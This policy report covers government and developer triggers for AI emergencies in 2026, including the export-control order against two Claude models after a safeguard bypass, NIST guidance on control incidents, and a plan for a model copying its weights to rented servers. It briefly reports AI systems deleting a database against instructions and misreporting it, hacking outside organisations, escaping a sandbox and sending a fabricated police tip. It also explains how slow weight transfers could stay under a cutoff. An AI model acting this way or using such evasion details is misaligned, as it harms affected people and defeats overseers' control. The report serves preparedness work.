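On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks, and that the company would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by then. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* adds that the delay had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Eadicicco (2026)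 reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a lead that size. It is also longer than any delay that Anthropic's biological threshold is known to have caused.

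A capability threshold may have played some part in Anthropic's training delay. Earlier in November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and attributed much of this to help from AI. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* describes this finding, which is close to the doubling in Anthropic's research threshold. The finding does not show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, which concerns progress in AI abilities as a whole and compares it with progress made without much help from AI. The Financial Times also reported that month that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Crossing the research threshold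 would have obliged Anthropic to delay only if its rivals were well behind or all very careful, and neither seems to be true.

Amodei also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may not use that model to make future models more capable. The aim is to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The waiting period is automatic because it starts when training ends, without anyone having to judge how dangerous the model is.

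The 14-day wait is also short. Amodei wants the law to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. If Anthropic trained such a model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep each one out of this research for about 15% of the time before its successor arrived. A 60-day wait would keep it out for about two-thirds of that time, and a 90-day wait for nearly all of it. Researchers can keep using the previous model throughout, so the rule slows them down by less than these percentages.

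Outsiders cannot easily check either measure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date, and that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the wait. It also notes that Anthropic had already told investors in October, before its shares went on sale, about a delay of more than a month. This is some evidence that the delay is real, because false statements to investors can lead to legal penalties. Independent evaluators inside the company could provide better evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to admit them, but Mowshowitz writes that the evaluators have not received all the access they were promised.

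### What the state laws make binding

Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required large developers of frontier models to publish such a framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

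New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

Both laws leave the most important choices to the developer: where to set the thresholds, which tests to run, what safeguards to apply and whether to promise a delay. A developer that promises a lot takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids, so the duty to comply may discourage precise commitments. Anthropic has written a compliance framework for these laws, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin says the framework contains nothing binding about how the company uses its models internally, where the danger from automated research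 would first appear.

A developer can also change its framework. California requires it to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Anthropic voluntarily published its change and reasons when it dropped its promise to pause, so such a requirement would not have prevented that change. An American nuclear plant, by contrast, must get the regulator's permission before replacing its scheme of emergency levels.

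The reporting rules are stronger, because it is easier to establish that an incident happened than that a model has a particular capability, and because the developer cannot rewrite the deadline. A report after 72 hours may help officials limit the damage or warn other companies, but neither law requires the developer to stop training while officials read it.

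## The American order against two Claude models, June 2026

The state laws leave each developer to decide when a model is too dangerous to release. In June 2026 the federal government made that decision itself, forcing Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after launch. The government had published no rule about when it would do this.

### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and security. It called for a classified benchmark to test how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spy agency, would use the results to decide which models were "covered frontier models".

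The developer of a covered model could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The section expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft had allowed up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry had pushed for 14.

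Giving access was voluntary for developers, but they could not refuse the label. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that the NSA would decide on the label using a benchmark "you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The agency would share its assessment with the developer only "as appropriate".

The order therefore had a secret trigger, which officials had until 1 August to work out, and a mild response, a closer look at models before release. Neither helped in June with a model already on sale.

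### Three days on the market

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend their software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters that block risky requests about hacking.

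Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that his researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon*, writes that it is unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to look for one. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so officials had reason to take the warning seriously.

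Amodei then had several calls with officials, and the two sides describe them differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing before then about a threat to national security. Both accounts may be partly right, since hours of argument about a bypass could have ended in a 90-minute ultimatum.

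Anthropic received the letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" the company needed a licence to export either model to any country or to transfer it to any foreign person, wherever that person was. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the wording. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

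### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic disputed the evidence the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the problem only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws found this way were minor and already known.

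Anthropic gave a fuller account at the end of the month in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to other models, and all of them could do it, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The news site Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had already used it, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

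Anthropic has a stake in the results of its own tests, but it named the models it used, so others can check them. The government published nothing comparable. On the public evidence, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little, because they could get the same help elsewhere.

Officials could reply that they were worried about what else the bypass might allow. The strength of that reply depends on how much can be inferred about a model from one narrow bypass. Anthropic suspects that no developer can prevent narrow bypasses altogether. Suppose that one new model in 20 has a hole large enough to give attackers serious help, and that skilled testers find a narrow bypass in 99% of those models and in 90% of the others. Finding one then raises the chance of a serious hole from 5% to about 5.5%. A flaw that testers would find in nearly every model is a poor reason to withdraw one of them. Evidence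 that an attacker had used the bypass to do damage would have been a much stronger reason.

### Why export-control law?

The government had no law written for this purpose, and its new executive order gave it no power to block a model. But export-control law let it act quickly. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a company at once, without public notice or comment, by sending it an "is informed" letter. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

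The legal question is whether sending a question to a model and reading the answer counts as receiving an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating it as one would stretch the rules considerably. Under the department's rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the foreigner receives the technology itself. A user of Fable 5 never sees the weights or the source code. The department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and had stated that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as an export.

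The department's best answer is that a rival can use distillation, training its own model on a stronger model's outputs. But engineers can also reverse-engineer a finished program's source code, and the rules still exempt finished programs from this kind of control. Lutnick's letter also restricted people from every country by relying on a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries, including Russia and China.

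Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic and thought the legal framework at least plausible, because some of a model's answers, such as information needed for a cyberattack, might be controlled technology. That would support a ban on certain answers more easily than a ban on the whole model. He also noted that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

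Even if the order was lawful, it was poorly matched to the danger. Its terms allowed American criminals to use Fable 5 but barred foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped repair the model. The order became a general shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones.

### Who decided, and what ended it

Lutnick signed the letter, but other officials were also involved. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei on one call that Amodei was making a bad decision. The executive order had just made the NSA director responsible for judging which models were dangerous, yet the Commerce Department, which had a different role, issued the restriction. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick who could restore access, on what criteria, and whether other models had the same ability (Office of Representative Liccardo,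 *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

The letter had no stand-down rule beyond "until further notice", so the two sides negotiated one. Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, and daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list, and their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

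Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the model, since they could vet a list of organisations but not the public.

Anthropic had trained a new filter for Fable 5. It stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, a share of its computing power for testing, and prompt reports of serious bypasses. It is hard to tell whether the filter or the promises ended the order, so another developer in the same position would not know which to offer.

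### The case for improvising

Officials went from Jassy's warning to a worldwide shutdown in about a day. They could also respond to something nobody had listed in advance. With no set trigger, developers could not tune a model to score just below it. Switching off software is also easy to reverse, which is a good reason to tolerate some false alarms.

The government was able to act quickly because it used an export-control letter, however, and a published trigger would not have slowed it down. Gaming is a reasonable worry with an enemy, who could use a published trigger to avoid the alarm, but the government wants a developer to change its behaviour in response to the rule. If Anthropic had known in May that it would lose the right to sell a model over a bypass of a certain severity, it could have tested for such a bypass and prepared a remedy.

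The lack of preparation made the response much broader than necessary. Anthropic could have built nationality checks if it had known that an order might depend on nationality. Better still, the government could have agreed with developers in advance on a smaller first step, such as sending all requests about software flaws to a weaker model while engineers worked on the filter. Instead, by Anthropic's account, the order recalled a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using it. Organisations that relied on Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software lost it for two weeks, which may have helped attackers more than the bypass did.

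The surprise order also made the government's motives look worse. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. A written trigger would have helped an honest official answer that question. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, feared that AI companies would now tell the government less about their models, which would leave it with fewer warnings.

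A pause of a day or two to check Amazon's report would have been defensible. Keeping Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks is much harder to justify, because the government had its own testers and Anthropic had said on the first day that other models could do the same.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging bypasses, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would have scored close to zero on the first measure. The scale could supply the trigger that was missing in June, but so far the companies have tied it only to their own responses, not the government's.

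### GPT-5.6 and the quiet request

The government's interest went beyond Anthropic. On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small number of organisations that the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration and said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

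This response was milder than the one in June. Nobody lost a product they were already using, and OpenAI had time to plan a limited release. But the public knew even less about the reasons. OpenAI had agreed to a request, so there was no order to challenge, whereas the Fable order was a letter that Bloomberg could publish and a company could challenge in court.

OpenAI had good reason to agree, because its main rival had just lost its best product overnight. After the order against Fable 5, an official told Axios that any future model above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government before release. That threshold is a kind of trigger, but a developer cannot tell where it is without access to both a rival's model and the government's tests. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary programme had become an involuntary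 approval system. That was a fair description of June, even though the executive order had ruled out such a system.

### A classified threshold and a published one

The White House finished its framework for voluntary reviews by the 1 August deadline and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the contents, based on accounts from people who attended briefings. The framework covers models that are closed (the developer keeps the weights private), have state-of-the-art abilities and pose risks to national security, but it does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. Several officials share the review, so no single office is in charge.

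The threshold is classified. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official defends withholding even the unclassified parts of the framework, saying that their being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four agencies for the documents, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

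Developers have still used it. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and found the review productive. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither side has to publish the results or disclose that a review took place. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to show new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that an American official told Politico this was the policy for every new frontier model.

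OpenAI's Astra also crossed a published threshold. OpenAI rates a model "critical" for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a whole attack from a general goal. This rating requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. In tests, Astra broke out of a protected browser and took control of the computer running it. The newspaper Al Bayan reports that OpenAI had paused parts of the model's development in August because early results suggested it might reach the critical level.

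| Measure | Trigger | Response | Who decides | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None stated; a reported bypass | Licence needed for all foreign access | Commerce secretary | Negotiation |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | None stated | Vetted customers only | Administration asks, OpenAI agrees | Government approval |
| August framework | Classified | Government access before release | NSA director applies the label, developer grants access | 30 days at most |
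| OpenAI's "critical" rating | Published | Stronger safeguards | OpenAI | OpenAI's own judgement |

OpenAI grades itself against this threshold, but the threshold is public, so outsiders could ask whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get around its limits on hacking, so 8.5% succeeded. In June the government had shut down Fable 5 over a single narrow bypass. The two cases are not directly comparable, because attempts vary in severity and OpenAI kept Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Nobody outside the process can tell whether the government applied the same standard to both companies.

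A developer that knows the test questions can train a model to handle them, which justifies keeping the questions secret but not the threshold. A classified threshold also lets officials waive the response without anyone noticing. That helped Kennedy after the loss of the U-2, but it is much less useful to a government that wants companies to prepare safeguards in advance.

The framework's largest gap is that it excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because the weights had never left its control. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no order can recall them, so a review before release is the government's only chance to act.

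## Government plans for AI emergencies

The American order of June 2026 did not follow a published plan. China had added AI to its national emergency plan the year before, and American agencies issued advice for developers that October. Both governments have written more about how to organise a response than about what should trigger one.

### China's list of emergencies

China issued a new National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025. The plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

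Chinese law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases: preventing and preparing for it, watching for warning signs, responding, and rebuilding. For AI, officials could test models before release in the first phase and watch for dangerous behaviour in the second. They also need a trigger for moving from watching to responding. Zhang and colleagues describe no such trigger for AI, and they write that much of the technical work remains to be done.

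In September 2025, a national standards committee came closer to tying responses to warning indicators, with guidelines for companies that offer generative AI services. The guidelines sort security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of user prompts and model responses. But the severity levels apply to incidents that have already begun, and most of the incidents are ordinary security problems such as tampering with a model.

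The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, proposed warning signs in July 2025. When a model approaches a "yellow line", its developer should add protections and oversight. Crossing a "red line", such as making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, can lead to limits on further development or release. The framework is voluntary, but Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require developers to adopt a similar one.

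Since August 2023, China has required companies to register any public generative AI service that could sway opinion, and the service must pass a security assessment before release. Washington had to improvise this power in June. China's assessment mainly concerns content, and it comes too late to prevent harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that Britain's main risk assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a yearly chance below 1 in 100,000. If an event that would kill everyone in Britain had a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, the expected deaths would be almost 700 a year. The cost-loss rule would support at least an inexpensive plan for such an event.

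### Ten American practices

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA), and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called on NIST to add AI to existing incident-response guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

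According to National Law Review, the agencies define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's rules, controls or security measures. The official term is "SI control incident", because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence". A *near-miss* is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

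If an agent in a closed test environment finds a way onto the internet and logs in to another company's server, that is a control incident. If a firewall stops the attempt at the last moment, that is a near-miss. But if a hacker has planted a hidden instruction telling the agent to break out, the agencies regard the action as instructed, so it is not a control incident even if the damage is identical.

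That distinction is useful to researchers studying why agents misbehave, but it makes the definition a poor trigger. An engineer responding to an alarm can see that an agent has reached an outside server, but may need days to find out whether a hacker told it to.

The agencies' advice on shutdowns avoids this problem. They recommend that developers have shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that fail or are tampered with, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They also recommend stopping the affected agents automatically and pausing similar ones. A failed monitor is a particularly good trigger because, like the loss of power that obliges a nuclear plant to declare an emergency, it can be identified without judging how capable or ill-intentioned the model is.

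The other practices cover preparation, recovery and reporting. Developers should give agents only the access they need, and assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the controls. Before restarting after an incident, developers should replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it. They should also notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, and share information about near-misses with the government.

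NIST plans further guidance and exercises, but MeriTalk reports that the agency's road map has no deadlines. The European Union has set more exact triggers, but the response they call for is only a report. Its voluntary Code of Practice gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

| Document | Who acts | What starts the response | Status |
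|---|---|---|---|
| China's National Emergency Response Plan, 2025 | Government | No trigger specific to AI is known | National plan |
| Chinese guidelines, September 2025 | AI service providers | An incident, graded by severity | Advice |
| Ten American practices, October 2026 | Developers | Unintended activity, failed controls or a failed monitor | Advice |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Developers | A serious incident | Voluntary way to meet legal duties |

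### Seven indicators and six warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has tried to supply the missing warning signs. Its February 2026 paper, *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), applies the intelligence agencies' method to AI, including Grabo's distinction between an indicator and an indication. The paper defines loss of control as a state in which an AI system has gone so far beyond its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results.

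The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. Pursuit of the wrong goal is the least obvious. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end. The agent's behaviour looked correct throughout training, but when the researchers moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and ran to the right.

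The think tank also proposed six warning levels, shown here in shortened form.

| Level | Main condition |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that agree |
| 3 | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
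| 5 | Control has failed, corrective measures do not work, and harm is occurring at scale |

The levels are hard to apply even to one of the think tank's own examples. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database against explicit instructions, filled it with more than 4,000 invented user records, and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the original. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see three indicators in this case, along with concealment and harm. The case therefore meets every condition for Level 4 except that such incidents be widespread. If one condition is enough, this incident would count as a "severe" warning for the whole world, but if all four are necessary, a single incident could do enormous damage without reaching Level 4.

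Another ambiguity arose in July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three outside organisations (The Korea Times, *AI industry debate*, 2026). The hacking would count as Level 1 because it happened during testing, even though the organisations were real.

A sudden jump in ability could also skip levels. The scale depends mostly on how common a behaviour has become, which suits the gradual loss of control that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think most likely. But if a new model is much better at evading its operators, its first serious incident could be a Level 5 emergency. At a nuclear plant, the shift manager can declare a general emergency without going through the lower classes, and an AI scale should allow the same. Any measure that takes months to prepare should begin at Level 2 or 3, because the think tank warns that by Level 4 the dangerous systems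 may already be in wide use.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not tie any level of their scale to a particular response, and they take no position on the current level. They say later publications will deal with mitigation. For now the scale, like Operation RYaN's list of signs, has no agreed action attached to it, though the scale does at least describe what each level means.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades loss of control by how severe and persistent the harm is, using three degrees: deviation, bounded and strict. This scale would handle a single catastrophic incident better, but officials would have to estimate the harm before they knew which degree applied.

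### When to alert other countries

A model that escapes in one country may end up on computers in another. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. An official goes through them in order, starting with whether AI caused the incident, and the answers determine whether to escalate it, send other countries an alert, or discard it.

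Three events lead to immediate escalation even if nobody has yet been harmed: a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model's weights escape or are stolen, or a developer loses control of its model. The idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report a single case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. California's law, by contrast, counts the loss of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage, as Gomez and colleagues read it. Copies of the model could spread before any such harm occurs.

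Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents, some real and some constructed. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to nothing. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign. They worked less well for harm that built up gradually, so one criterion lets officials assess related incidents together. The allies in Berlin had no such rule for small restrictions on access.

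The people who wrote the criteria also applied them, so the trial provides little evidence about whether duty officers in different countries would reach the same answers. It did show how much the criteria depend on data, since a trigger is useless if the only people who can see that it has been met have no duty to tell anyone.

### A power to block training

In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies put more time into safeguards. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined a law for leading developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. It would also include his waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers use new models in AI research, though he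 opposes a general pause.

The waiting period would start automatically, but the power to block training would be a prepared option because an official would have to decide that a particular run was too risky.

That decision would be difficult because nobody can test a model before it exists, and the test results for its predecessor may arrive after the new training run has begun. The government could try to predict the new model's abilities, but Anthropic abandoned its own safety margin because its staff could not predict abilities well enough.

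The safeguards are easier to check. Before a run starts, inspectors could try to reach the internet from inside the training system, switch off a monitor to see whether the agents stop, and try to copy the weights out. If any safeguard failed, the run would not start. Such an inspection might have caught the gap that let an OpenAI agent reach a public chatbot in September. It would not show that a model was harmless, but it would give officials a reason to block a run without relying on a forecast.

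Rivals could gain from any block or delay. A law would partly address this because it would bind every American developer at once, but it would not bind Chinese developers. Their gain would depend on the length of the delay. If the waiting period slowed American progress by 10% and Chinese developers advanced at the previous American pace, they would catch up by about five weeks a year and take about five years to close a six-month lead. If the government instead blocked all frontier training for six months, that lead could disappear by the end of the block.

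The objection is therefore weak against a delay of a few days or weeks after a specific failure, but much stronger against an open-ended halt. David Sacks raised a different objection. He called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. A published inspection standard would partly protect against that, because smaller companies could see exactly which requirements they had to meet.

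### What officials did in exercises

RAND has tested how officials might handle an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises in which ten to sixteen players spend two hours on a two-turn scenario, usually without preparation. In four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, the players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council. They first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

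The players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent, and some of these responses were incompatible. They also said that the United States had no plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. A plan triggered by "loss of control of an AI system" would not have helped in the first turn, because nobody yet knew that this had happened. Any plan should therefore start with steps that are useful regardless of who the attacker is, such as isolating infected machines and switching to backup communications.

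RAND ran a larger series of 26 games between June 2025 and February 2026 on what happens when AI outpaces governments, including a possible collapse of technical control. The five scenarios included Cyber Surprise, Remote Control and two about energy. RAND wanted to collect the questions players could not answer, and the capabilities and written procedures they wished they had. Games are good for this, but they cannot show how likely a scenario is, how often a proposed trigger would give a false alarm, or whether a procedure that players asked for would work.

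Based on a separate set of 26 games about economic disruption, RAND's *Infinite Potential* recommends that governments authorise emergency fiscal measures in advance, to start when job losses from AI cross a threshold.

European officials had similar trouble deciding when to trigger an emergency response. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the players' own government had backed and funded, for large numbers of cyberattacks. The officials spent time debating whether this was a national crisis or a routine problem because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting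 their own mistake in backing the model.

In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with open weights and few safeguards, and the government lost most of its leverage. A rule restricting FlowGPT would do little at that point, so a plan also needs measures that work without controlling any model, such as repairing vulnerable systems.

Throughout the exercises, the officials had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, had found the same weakness a year earlier. Detection depended mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and there was no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They suggested that governments consider mandatory reporting, whistleblower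 protection and better tracking of computing power. Each would give officials evidence that the developer's management does not control.

### Counting what a government would need

In a pilot study of August 2026, Mengesha and his colleagues collected 28 varied AI crisis scenarios, covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. They asked what a government would have to be able to do in each scenario, rather than which crisis was most likely. They listed 65 government capabilities, each consisting of an action and a target, such as containing a model or containing its computing power.

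Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities. For each scenario, they asked whether the capability was relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then scored how well it would work and what side effects it would have. They did the rating themselves, and no capability had more than two ratings, so they present the numbers as an illustration of the method.

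Governments would have to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. The loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding, and some needed 12 of the 13 at once with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 has a 90% chance of working and failures are independent, the chance that all of them work is

0.9¹² ≈ 0.28

Even if each essential part of a response has a 95% chance of working, the chance that they all work is only about 54%. A government that prepares for most of the problem may therefore gain little, unless it can design a response with fewer essential parts.

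Coordination ranked near the top under most of the priorities a government might choose. The study recommends naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance, which costs almost nothing. It does not specify triggers.

### A worked plan: a model copies itself to rented computers

One of the study's examples is an unreleased model that copies itself to computers rented from a cloud company. Suppose a developer is testing such a model on long programming tasks. The model finds a password in a file, uses it to rent machines elsewhere, and begins sending its own weights there. The table shows what a plan for this event might contain. The last column includes only published plans and guidance. Some countries may have classified plans, or general emergency powers that would cover such an event.

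| Part of the plan | In this case | Does any country have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Data leaving the machines that hold the weights for an unapproved address | American advice to developers |
| Evidence standard | One alarm for the first step; the cloud company's records as well for the stronger step | None known |
| Who would see it | The developer, then the cloud company | No government known to have its own means of detection |
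| Who decides | A duty officer for the first step, a minister for the stronger one | None known |
| First reversible step | Stop the agent and freeze the rented machines | American advice covers the developer's part only |
| Stronger step | All cloud companies search for copies; the developer stops training | None known |
| Legal power | Orders that bind cloud companies as well as the developer | No law known that was written for this |
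| Stand-down rule | Orders expire unless renewed; training resumes after an independent check | American advice covers the developer's restart only |

The first response has to be automatic because the transfer is so fast. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, has 2 terabytes of weights, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry in about 27 minutes. Software that cuts the connection once 20 gigabytes have gone to an unapproved address would act after 16 seconds, with 99% of the weights still inside. The limit should apply to the total over several months, since a model that sent 19 gigabytes a day could otherwise send all its weights in about 15 weeks without triggering the cutoff.

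Government officials might learn of the transfer much later. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by a security company executive, lists some recent delays. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody detected it for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days. The plan would need to require developers to report an attempted copy within about an hour, whether or not it caused harm.

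The cloud company's records matter because they are separate from the developer's logs. A model that can reach the developer's logs might alter them, and two alarms based on the same log do not independently confirm each other. The evidence is much stronger if the cloud company's own records show a new account receiving the same amount of data at the same time. The company could see this without reading its customer's files.

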